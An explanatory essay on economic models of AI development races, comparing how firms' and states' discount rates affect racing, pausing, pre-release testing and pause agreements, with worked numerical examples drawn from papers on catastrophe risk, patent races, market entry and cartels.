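Two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh model a pair of firms that discount the future and face a disaster that would ruin both. *Racing to Ruin* finds that the discount rate has no effect on the limits of the race, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that impatient firms are more likely to race than patient ones. The results are compatible because patience gives more weight to whatever comes later. In the first paper, the gain and the danger from continuing arrive together, so patience does not change the balance between them. In the second, the danger builds up as the race goes on, so patient firms give it more weight.

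### When stopping ends the danger

Each firm in *Racing to Ruin* decides only when to stop developing its technology for good. Until then, the technology advances at a steady speed. The firm earns profits throughout, and these rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. During the race, a disaster may strike at a hazard rate λ, which depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster would end both firms' profits permanently. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

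This fits a disaster that happens when a developer crosses an unknown threshold, for example by building a system nobody can control. Firms that stop short of the threshold are safe.

Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. It earns π a year, and if it stops too, it will earn π forever, which is worth π/r today. If it continues for a short time ε instead, it earns πε in the meantime. Its later profits are higher by a proportion mε, where m is the rate at which better technology raises profit. But they are worth less by a proportion (r + λ)ε, because they are further away and a disaster may prevent them. The net gain from continuing is

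πε + (π/r) × (m − r − λ)ε = (π/r) × (m − λ)ε

The firm therefore stops when m, the proportional gain in profit, has fallen to λ, the hazard rate. The discount rate r cancels because the firm earns πε while it continues, which is exactly what it loses by postponing the later profits. r remains only in the factor π/r, which changes the size of the gain but not whether it is positive. In the testing example, the developer earned nothing from its product while it waited, so nothing offset the loss from waiting.

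In one of the paper's numerical examples, if the time unit is a year, better technology raises the total prize at a rate of 0.3 a year. When the firms are level, pulling ahead also wins customers from the rival, which adds 0.5 to a firm's rate of gain. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year, grows by about half each year, and reaches 0.8, the total rate of gain, after 3.5 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms stop then. By that time, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78%.

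If the firms could sign a binding agreement to stop together, neither would win customers from the other, so only the 0.3 would count. They would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. Competition therefore raises the chance of disaster by 56 percentage points, and the result is the same whether the firms discount at 1% or 50%.

The race lasts at most 3.5 years because each firm can see what the other does. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. In Tan's model, by contrast, a shared disaster cancels out of the choice between leading and following, because neither player can make the other stop. The race also has a lower limit of 1.9 years, which is when the last firm would stop if its rival had never started. Neither limit depends on the discount rate, r, although in some versions of the race r can affect where between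 them the firms stop.

### Late news and doubts about the rival

The discount rate matters again if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The first firm to stop loses ground, and the danger continues until the other firm notices. Stopping first means accepting these losses now in return for a safe income later, which a patient firm is more willing to do.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a constant hazard λ. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If λ exceeds α, firms that see each other perfectly stop at once. With slower news, a race that never ends becomes a possible equilibrium when the average delay is longer than

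(λ − α + β)/(rα)

In the example, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The longest safe delay is 15 years at a discount rate of 10% and five years at 30%. Even impatient firms could probably learn of a rival's halt within five years, so for these values only very poor monitoring would be a problem. The limit would be much shorter if the danger only slightly exceeded the gain from racing and the rival's progress did little harm.

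A firm might also fear that its rival will never stop. Even with instant news, it will stop first only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to be willing to stop. With the same values, that probability must be at least 4.7% at a discount rate of 10% and 11.4% at 30%. Below that threshold, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Patient firms therefore need less trust, though even impatient firms need little in this example because the danger is so high.

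### When the danger outlasts the race

Stopping development does not remove every danger. If criminals can misuse a system already on sale, that risk continues after its developer stops work on the next one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger from existing technology "state risk" and danger from developing new technology "transition risk".

At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard stays at its highest level forever. A firm that stops then has profits worth π/(r + λ) instead of π/r. Stopping no longer removes the hazard, and its only benefit is that the hazard doesn't get any higher. The firm stops when

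m ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. The permanent increase in danger does most of its harm in later years, so a higher discount rate makes it count for less and prolongs the race.

In the example with the binding agreement, m is 0.3 and λ′ is 0.4 times λ, so under the rule the firms should stop when the hazard rate reaches three times the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, they would stop immediately because the hazard is already above that level. At 10% they would stop after one year, and at 20% after 2.7 years. Without the agreement, m is 0.8 and the right side of the rule never exceeds 0.4, so the rule sets no limit on the race at any discount rate. Patience therefore makes these firms stop sooner only if they have first found a way to stop competing for customers.

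Under this rule, a constant hazard, however severe, has a λ′ of zero, so it cannot stop the race. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every stage makes the firms race for longer, because they have less future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### A race against safety work

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the firms more freedom. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to one, and can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, the hazard rate depends on how far ahead the firm is. A pause therefore reduces the danger gradually, as safety research catches up.

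A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, a firm that is behind catches up, and then both pace, advancing only as fast as safety research does. But if they start too far above the safety level, they race even under the second pattern, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

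To compare the patterns, take two firms that are level with each other and with safety research. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger, so each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rises as capability pulls away from safety. The paper summarises this rising hazard in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the rising one. (It is unrelated to the effective discount rate.) With an effective hazard λₑ, each dollar of current profit in a race is worth

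1/(r − (α − β) + λₑ)

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when λₑ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the two firms give up by pacing. Below this lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, since either firm could do better by racing.

A higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. By pacing for a while, the leader avoids danger but gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its profits. Pacing while the rival races is worthwhile if λₑ exceeds (1 − g)α, and then racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, a firm paces if it expects its rival to pace and races if it expects its rival to race.

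### Why impatience favours racing

The discount rate affects the outcome through the effective hazard, not through either cutoff. The effective hazard is an average of the hazards at every later date of the race, weighted by the present value of the profits the firm expects to earn at each date. An impatient firm gives most weight to the early part of the race, when capability is only slightly ahead of safety and the hazard is low. Its effective hazard is therefore lower than a patient firm's, even though both face the same danger.

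If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety and then stays there, the average hazard equals that level at any discount rate, so patience makes no difference. Proposition 1 of the paper includes this result and also shows that a higher discount rate favours racing if the hazard grows with the gap between capability and safety.

In the paper's main numerical example, the hazard is κ times the gap. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set κ at 6.4124 so that the effective hazard is 0.90 when r = 3. They report only that value. The other values in the table come from applying their formulas,

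R = ∫₀^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)t − κ(1 − g)t²/2) dt

λₑ = 1/R − (r − α + β)

where R is the value of racing per dollar of current yearly profit.

| Discount rate r | Yearly rate if one time unit is 20 years | Effective hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 15% | 0.90 | Pacing or racing |
| 6 | 30% | 0.53 | Pacing or racing |
| 8 | 40% | 0.41 | Racing only |

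The model does not measure time in years, so r = 3 does not mean 300% a year. The second column shows the annual rates if a unit lasts 20 years, an arbitrary choice that puts them in the range that firms and investors use. Under that assumption, a race between the two firms has a 33% chance of causing a disaster within ten years and an 80% chance within 20. The effective hazard equals the danger the race reaches after seven years for a firm that discounts at 10%, and after two and a half years for one that discounts at 40%.

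Racing becomes possible at a discount rate of about 12.5%, and pacing becomes impossible at about 32%. Between these rates, a range that includes the average hurdle rate of 15% and a venture capitalist's target of 30%, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At r = 3, pacing is worth 16% more to each firm than racing, but a firm can't get that gain by slowing down alone. In the paper's example, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then races, earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

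The 20-year unit also implies that profits grow by only about 5% a year when both firms race, much more slowly than AI companies have grown recently. With a time unit of one year, profits would grow 2.7-fold every year. The model would then allow only discount rates above 100%, because r must exceed α − β for an endless race without a disaster to have a finite value. The model is not suited to calculating the discount rate at which a real company would start to race.

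Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. This holds even when the hazard is constant and patience has no effect. But in the example where the hazard is proportional to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is mild enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

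### Progress that a rival cannot see

The results so far assume that each firm always knows how capable the other's technology is. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may find out late that a company has broken an understanding to pace development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each new advance stays hidden, and earns nothing, until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag.

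A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too. The firm benefits from the lead soon after the first deployment, but the danger comes later, when both firms are racing. A patient firm gives that later danger more weight, so it would take a longer lag in the rival's response to tempt it to cheat.

This holds even with a constant hazard, where patience made no difference before. With the same α, β and g and a constant hazard of 0.75, the paper's formula gives a longest workable lag of 0.43 time units at r = 2, 0.27 at r = 3 and 0.12 at r = 6. If a unit is 20 years, these lags are 8.6, 5.3 and 2.5 years. Actual lags between internal use and release are probably much shorter, but the limit falls as r rises, so secrecy is a bigger problem for impatient firms.

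As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outsiders see internal progress. An evaluator from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, could work inside the company and report progress before deployment. This would shorten or remove the lag without requiring anyone to become more patient.

### When patience favours racing

Patience also raises the value of winning, and if the danger comes early and the reward late, this can outweigh its effect on caution. Imagine a firm that earns $1 billion a year. It can start a project that has a 20% chance of destroying its business straight away. If all goes well, the project brings in an extra $1 billion a year, starting ten years from now. Starting the project is worthwhile if

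0.8 × (1 + e^(−10r)) > 1

which is true for any discount rate below 13.9%. A patient firm takes the risk, while an impatient one protects its current income.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar effect when it allows more complicated agreements between the firms. With a constant hazard λ between the two cutoffs, firms can do better than pacing if r + λ is less than α. They take turns developing beyond the safe level, and each accepts a period of danger because it expects to profit from its own turn. If α is 2 and λ is 0.6, this requires r to be below 1.4, or 7% a year if one unit of time is 20 years. Very patient firms can therefore sustain an agreement that is more profitable than pacing but more dangerous.

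Discounting also limits how much a lead is worth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that endless racing is the only possible outcome when the danger is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount heavily enough. In the example, this requires r plus the effective hazard to exceed 5. More patient firms care more about the later profits from a large lead. For them, the proof no longer rules out other outcomes, such as one firm moving far ahead while the other holds back. That outcome is not necessarily safer, because the danger depends on the firm in front.

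### Danger as a source of impatience

So far the discount rate has been fixed, but the danger may change it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient. People who care about their children can partly or fully offset their own mortality by having descendants who will enjoy the future. Extinction would leave no descendants, so the whole of that risk is added to the discount rate.

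Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces people's incentive to invest in preventing it, and they suggest this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. The formula for a danger that persists after a race has the same feature, because it adds λ to r.

But this depends on how much of the danger an investment would remove. Suppose a society discounts at 3% a year, apart from the risk of extinction, and would enjoy a benefit of 1 a year for as long as it survived. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, that future is worth 25, and removing the risk would raise its value to 33. If the risk is 5% a year, the future is worth 12.5, and cutting the risk to 4% would add only 1.8. Removing the whole 5% would add nearly 21, more than twice the gain from removing a risk of 1%. A higher risk therefore makes a small reduction less valuable but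 makes removing the risk entirely more valuable. A developer that could reduce only its own small part of the danger would have less reason to do so when the total danger was high.

### What a planner would choose

A firm counts only its own losses from a disaster. The economist Charles Jones asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) what a planner who cared about everybody's lives and living standards would do. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year people use it. They can stop at any time, and the danger then ends. The planner stops when

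δ × v = g

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life compared with a year's consumption, and g is here the growth rate from AI. The rule resembles the one in *Racing to Ruin*, and it has no discount rate either. Its additional term is v, which Jones puts at about 6 today. At the start, the planner would therefore accept a yearly risk of at most 1.7% for 10% growth. A firm that lost only its profits in a disaster would accept 10%.

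As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about how satisfaction grows with consumption, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the planner has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off more quickly (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), a planner following the same rule stops AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. The result depends heavily on how much people value great wealth, even when their patience stays the same.

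Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether slowing down is safer in the long run. In their basic model, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% yearly risk and lasts 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 39%. Moving through it twice as fast would cut this to 22%. A catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed if technology never becomes safe, and also if progress stops for good at a level with any danger.

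Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. Richer societies are willing to give up more, so danger may first rise with technology and then fall. They find that this generally strengthens the case for faster progress, whatever the planner's discount rate. A perfectly patient planner concerned only with survival might therefore prefer speed, whereas patience leads to more caution in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

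The models disagree because they make different assumptions about where safety comes from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, moving faster also brings safer technology closer. In the model of pacing, safety research advances at its own speed, so faster development only widens the gap between technology and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example of this second case, in which the yearly danger is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule. Civilisation then has a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows faster than linearly.

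Their argument for speed requires all technologies to advance together, including those that protect people. A race between AI companies mainly speeds up capability, so it is closer to their counterexample unless the companies' systems speed up safety research just as much. Their argument is also weaker for transition risk. If every new experiment carries a fixed danger, running experiments sooner leaves the total danger unchanged, and only skipping some reduces it.

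### Known dangers and identical firms

Firms in the two racing models know the hazard rate exactly, but real developers don't, and disagreements about the danger can matter as much as differences in patience. In the example with r = 3, halving κ lowers the effective hazard from 0.90 to 0.54, while doubling the discount rate to 6 instead lowers it to 0.53. Informed people disagree about the danger of advanced AI by much more than a factor of two, so persuading a developer that the danger is real may increase its caution more than making it more patient would.

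In both papers, a disaster costs firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. The speed of safety research is also fixed, so a firm cannot shorten a pause by moving researchers from capability to safety. A real company could do this, so pacing would cost it less than in the model.

Each model has only two firms, and they are identical. The argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms, since each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to notice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not extend its argument in this way, and with more firms, a single refusal to pace could restart the race. Because the firms in each model share the same discount rate, neither paper covers a race between a patient company and an impatient one.

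## Rivals with different discount rates

Rivals in a race often have different discount rates. A large company may pay 8% a year for capital while a start-up's investors want 30%. Models that give both firms the same rate cannot test which one sets the pace. Economists have studied races between unequally patient firms since the 1980s, mostly with patents and new markets in mind. In much of this work the more patient firm sets the pace, although one might expect the less patient firm to do so because its rival has to keep up.

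### A race run in turns

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns moving towards a finishing line. On each turn, a player chooses how much to spend on research, and spending more moves it further. The first to reach the line wins the prize, and neither gets its spending back. Each player always knows where the other is. They may differ in their distance from the line, their skill at research, how much they value the prize and how heavily they discount the future.

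Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both players and moving x steps in one turn costs x². Waiting one turn reduces a payoff to 95% of its value for the patient player and to 75% for the impatient one. Either would pay up to 100 to win immediately, so either would be willing to cover up to 10 steps in a single turn. Spreading the work over several turns costs less but delays the prize. With no rival, the patient player could make a profit starting from almost 45 steps away, and the impatient one from almost 20.

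With a rival, a player who is within 10 steps of the finish while the other is further away has effectively won. It is not worthwhile for the other to finish in one turn, and the leader can finish as soon as it feels threatened. Players further back therefore compete to get within 10 steps first. A jump to that range is worthwhile for the patient player from up to 17.8 steps away, but for the impatient player only from 14.9, because the prize would arrive a few turns later and the delay reduces its value more for the impatient player. Repeating the argument for greater distances gives a series of limits.

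| Limit | Patient player | Impatient player |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Second | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Third | 23.8 | 17.4 |

A player wins if it is inside one of its limits and its rival is outside the limit in the same row. If both start 16 steps away, the patient player wins and the impatient one gives up at once, although it could have made a small profit without a rival. The patient player can win even if it starts further away, at 23 steps against its rival's 18. If both start 12 steps away, neither has this advantage and whoever moves first wins.

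In the race from 16 steps, the patient player finishes in nine turns, as it would with no rival. The impatient player would have finished in six on its own. Harris and Vickers find that the winner often behaves as if it were the only player, and that competition can affect its behaviour only at the start of the race.

If its rival stays out of the race, a developer that discounts at 5% a year could test for the eight and a half months it would choose with no rival, as long as it could cut the tests short if the rival began to catch up. The rival stays out because it expects the leader to respond, and near the end of the race the leader might respond by releasing a system it had not finished testing.

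Patience does not help at the very end of the race, since the first limit is 10 steps for both players. A lower discount rate raises a player's limits only from the second one on, according to *Patent Races and Market Structure*, the doctoral thesis in which Vickers (1985) sets out the model in detail. When both players are within one turn of the finish line, as two developers with finished systems are, whoever has the turn finishes immediately.

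The example gives the prize the same value for both players. If the prize is instead a steady profit that lasts forever, a developer that discounts at 5% values it at 20 years' profit, while one that discounts at 30% values it at just over three years' profit. The patient developer would then have an advantage on the last turn as well.

The results are this stark partly because the model has no randomness. Vickers thought that adding uncertainty or hidden information to it would be very difficult, so he built simpler models with uncertain progress. In one, the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize. The players compete hard while they are close and ease off once one of them leads, but the one behind never stops completely. A leader that paused to test would therefore run some risk. AI developers overtake one another every few weeks, which looks more like the close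 contest than the race with a clear leader.

Vickers also examines a race in which one player, the defender, only wants to stop the other from winning. If the defender is far enough ahead, both stop and nobody claims the prize. Similarly, a state that wanted superintelligence only to keep a rival from having it first would have no reason to finish building it. Vickers left discounting out of this version because it would make the defender's calculations depend on when its rival would win, which made the model too hard to solve. The model therefore cannot show whether a patient defender would hold out longer.

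### Why a patient firm may enter a market first

*Preemptive competition between two firms with different discount rates* (Nishihara, 2020), a discussion paper published in a journal in 2021, studies two firms deciding when to enter a new market. Entry costs each firm 10. The market level, which is the yearly profit a firm would earn there alone, grows by 5% a year on average but fluctuates a good deal. Once both firms have entered, each earns half the market level.

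Entry costs money at once and brings income later, so a patient firm values it more. With a market level of 0.5, a permanent monopoly would be worth 0.5/(0.07 − 0.05) = 25 to a firm that discounts at 7%, but only 0.5/(0.08 − 0.05) = 16.7 to one that discounts at 8%. One percentage point matters so much because the 5% growth rate offsets most of each firm's discount rate.

With these two rates, the impatient firm would rather be first than second once the market level passes 0.707. The patient firm would like to wait until 0.953, since the market might shrink after it had paid to enter. But it would lose first place by waiting that long, so it enters at 0.707. The impatient firm then waits until 2.154, because it will get only half the profit. At the average growth rate, the market takes about 22 years to grow from 0.707 to 2.154.

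A rival with a 10% discount rate does not want to go first until the market level reaches 1.059, so the patient firm can wait until 0.953, as it would with no rival. The table shows how the patient firm's entry changes with its rival's discount rate. The rows for 7% and 9% come from applying Nishihara's formulas.

| Rival's discount rate | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at |
|---|---|---|
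| 7%, the same as the patient firm's | 0.57 | 1.91 |
| 8% | 0.707 | 2.154 |
| 9% | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| 10% | 0.953 | 2.643 |

The first entry therefore comes later when the rival is less patient. Moving from 0.707 to 0.953 takes about six years at the average growth rate. Once the rival's discount rate reaches about 9.5%, further increases don't affect the first entry.

A patient firm also has more to gain from waiting, since it minds less if profits start later. When the firms' costs are equal, the higher value it places on entry outweighs the gain from waiting, so the patient firm enters first. Nishihara proves this for a market where the second firm earns nothing and for one where the second firm's entry doesn't reduce the first firm's profits. For cases in between, he relies on numerical examples.

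The impatient firm can enter first if entry costs the patient firm more. Suppose the patient firm pays 10 and the impatient firm 8.8. With the figures above, the patient firm still enters first. The impatient firm enters first if the market becomes more volatile (a standard deviation of more than 22.7% a year instead of 20%), or if each firm keeps at least 61.2% of the lone firm's profit after the other enters. Slower growth has the same effect. These changes all make waiting more attractive relative to entering, and the patient firm responds to them more strongly. It can still earn more than its rival when it enters second.

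When the first firm takes the whole market, the impatient firm needs a much larger cost advantage. With discount rates of 7% and 8%, it goes first only if its cost is below 6.7, compared with 8.8 when being first brings no advantage.

The evidence for this theory is indirect. Nishihara cites studies in which larger firms and firms with more financial skill tended to enter markets earlier. Such firms probably have lower discount rates, but they differ from their competitors in many other ways, and he knew of no study that tested discount rates directly. He also mentions the very large passenger aircraft that Airbus launched ahead of Boeing, although Airbus was smaller and had less money. Subsidies lowered Airbus's costs and the market was uncertain, which fits the conditions for a reversal.

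Nishihara points out that optimism can look like patience. Suppose two firms both discount at 7%, but one puts the yearly chance of the market disappearing at 1% and the other at 4%. Their effective rates are about 8% and 11%, so the optimist tends to enter first. In an AI race, a developer that seems patient might simply take the danger of a disaster less seriously.

### Two developers with finished systems

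The testing example seems to support the idea that the least patient rival sets the pace. A developer that discounts at 30% a year would release its system at once, while one that discounts at 5% would prefer to test for eight and a half months. If the first to release takes the whole prize, the patient developer has to release first or give up the prize.

This is the opposite of the order in Nishihara's model, where the patient firm is more eager to move. His firms are waiting for a larger market, not a safer product. The market grows by 5% a year, less than either firm's discount rate, so neither would wait for growth alone. They wait because entry is expensive and they might regret it. In the testing example, release is free and waiting makes success more likely, but only the patient developer thinks the improvement is worth the delay.

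However, replacing the impatient rival with a patient one would not slow the release. Let q be the chance of disaster if a developer releases after t years, P the prize, and S the share of it that goes to the second developer. Suppose both get their shares when the first system is released. At a discount rate r, the two positions are worth

Leader: e^(−rt) × (1 − q) × (1 − S) × P

Follower: e^(−rt) × (1 − q) × S × P

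The discount factor is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better whenever S is less than half, at any date and any discount rate. Each developer therefore wants to release just before the other, and the planned date gets earlier until both are ready to release today. Two developers that both discount at 5% would do the same. If the prize is $10 billion, releasing at once instead of after eight and a half months costs a patient developer only about $420 million of expected value, while coming second costs it all of that value. Releasing at once also raises the chance of disaster from 2.4% to 10%.

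The result changes if release is expensive. Suppose a developer must spend $3.2 billion at release, perhaps on computing power for its customers, and then earns $1 billion a year forever if the system is safe. That income is worth $20 billion to a developer that discounts at 5% and $3.33 billion to one that discounts at 30%. With a 10% chance of disaster, the impatient developer would spend $3.2 billion for an expected return worth $3 billion. It won't release until testing has cut the chance of disaster to 4%, which takes five and a half months. Until then, the patient developer can keep testing without risking first place.

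| Discount rates of the two developers | If release costs nothing | If release costs $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | Release at once | Release at once |
| 5% and 30% | Release at once | Release after 5.5 months |
| 30% and 30% | Release at once | Release after 5.5 months |

In the right-hand column, the race between two patient developers is the most dangerous. The figures are invented, and if the cost were less than $3 billion, even the impatient developer would be ready to release today. For a finished AI system, the left-hand column is probably more realistic, since a developer can add much of the computing power as customers arrive. The right-hand column resembles the earlier decision whether to start a large training run that costs billions of dollars before it earns anything. Patient developers are likely to start such runs sooner.

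A patient developer might also choose to come second if second place were worth nearly as much as first. Suppose each developer's share is fixed and the second is paid only when it releases its own system. The patient developer could then let its rival release first and spend eight and a half months testing its own system. It would prefer this if the second share were at least 49% of the prize. A developer that discounts at 30% would need 50%, so even a large difference in patience barely changes the share required.

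What a developer could lose in a disaster may matter more. If lawsuits and damage to its other business would cost it more than nine times the prize, releasing with a 10% risk of disaster has a negative expected value. A large company might concede for this reason while a start-up with little to lose went ahead. The start-up would then set the pace because of its small assets, not its high discount rate. Conceding would not, however, protect the large company from a disaster that hit everyone.

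### One discount rate for everyone in AI models

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published model of an AI race in which rivals have different discount rates. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same rate in *Racing to Ruin*, and Fernández Domingos and Han use a single discount factor for both players. Roussel and colleagues have states choose only once and leave timing to later work, and discounting cancels out of Tan's comparison. Cimpeanu and colleagues study "heterogeneous settings", but their developers differ in how many rivals they have, not in how patient they are.

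The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are identical too. If a unit of time in its main example lasts 20 years, two firms that discount at 10% a year always pace and two that discount at 40% always race. Nobody has worked out what happens when a firm that discounts at 10% competes with one that discounts at 40%. The patient firm might slow down and let the other lead, or it might race as well.

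The effect that unequal rates would have is easier to see in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, where a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. All three laboratories discount at 3% a year, and each accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. The discount rate counts three times in this threshold because a laboratory that speeds up keeps the whole benefit but bears only a third of the added danger.

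If one laboratory discounts at 30% instead, its hurdle rises to about 15. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory with a hurdle of 10.6 already puts as much computing power into research as it can, so the impatient one does the same and finishes in 14.6 months instead of 18. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 39%, and each rival's chance falls to about 30%.

Yet the other two laboratories hardly change speed, because their hurdles depend on how much an extra month of progress would improve their own odds, which has barely changed. The total chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 77%. If a small head start were enough to win the whole prize, the others would have much more reason to speed up too.

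### Agreements between unequal partners

The least patient rival matters more when developers try to agree to wait. The closest theory concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) studies cartels whose members discount differently, and *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) builds on it.

Two firms sell the same product and agree on a price and on shares of the market. Either can cheat by charging slightly less, which wins it the whole market for one period. After that the firms compete until neither makes any profit. If a firm gets a share s of the market and has a discount factor of δ per period, it keeps the agreement when

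s ≥ 1 − δ

A firm with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 needs 20% of the market to keep to the agreement, and one with δ = 0.3 needs 70%. Equal shares would fail because the less patient firm would cheat, but giving it 70% and the other firm 30% would satisfy both. Such an agreement is possible whenever the two discount factors add up to at least 1.

An agreement between developers to finish testing before each release would work similarly. A developer that cheated would have the market to itself until the other found out and responded. Suppose one discounts at 5% a year and the other at 30%. If they share the market equally, the impatient developer will keep to the agreement only if the response would come within 2.3 years. The patient developer's limit is almost 14 years. If the impatient developer got 78% of the market, the limit for both would be five years.

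AI developers can probably respond to a rival's release within months, so a discount rate of 30% would not by itself break such an agreement. The fear that someone else will take the market is a greater problem. If the hazard rate for that is 1 a year, the limit on response time with equal shares falls to 6.4 months, and the best unequal split raises it only to 7.1 months. Adjusting the shares achieves little because the hazard is the same for both developers and far larger than the difference in their patience. If a single early release could win the market for good, no division of the market would sustain the agreement.

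Patience also affects how the partners divide the market. According to Andersson, firms in Harrington's model agree on equal shares whenever both discount factors exceed 0.5. Andersson finds this surprising for unequal firms and models the bargaining as alternating offers. In this model, a patient firm can hold out for better terms, but it must leave its partner enough to keep the partner from cheating.

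For example, if a patient firm has a discount factor of 0.95 and its partner has one of 0.75, the patient firm could bargain for 87% of the market if cheating were impossible. But its partner would cheat if it got less than 25%, so the patient firm settles for 75% if it makes the first offer and 71% if its partner does. Impatience weakens a firm's bargaining position but also makes its demand for a minimum share credible.

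Rivals may find it harder to agree on terms than to prevent cheating. Andersson quotes a survey of real cartels by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, who found that bargaining problems undermined collusion much more often than secret cheating did. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes they examined.

Market shares need not stay fixed. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024), the less patient firms take the largest share at first and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. All the firms gain from this order because the impatient ones care most about early profits. Developers could not simply copy it, since dividing up a market is illegal in most countries. But a government that wanted a joint delay could offer the less patient developer something valuable early on, such as cheap computing power or a public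 contract.

States face a similar problem when one of them gains less from a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Inspections can deter a secret advance, but the agreement can last only while they cost no more than the smaller of the two countries' gains from it.

That limit gets tighter over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement would need less and less time to reach the leader's level. The follower would need 12 months at first, but only 5.7 after two years. Quicker cheating requires more inspection, and in Gan's example the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months.

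The countries Gan describes differ in capability, not patience, but unequal patience could have a similar effect. An impatient government would give less weight to avoiding a catastrophe years later, yet it would have to pay for inspectors from the first month, so it would probably be the first to decide that the pause was no longer worth continuing.
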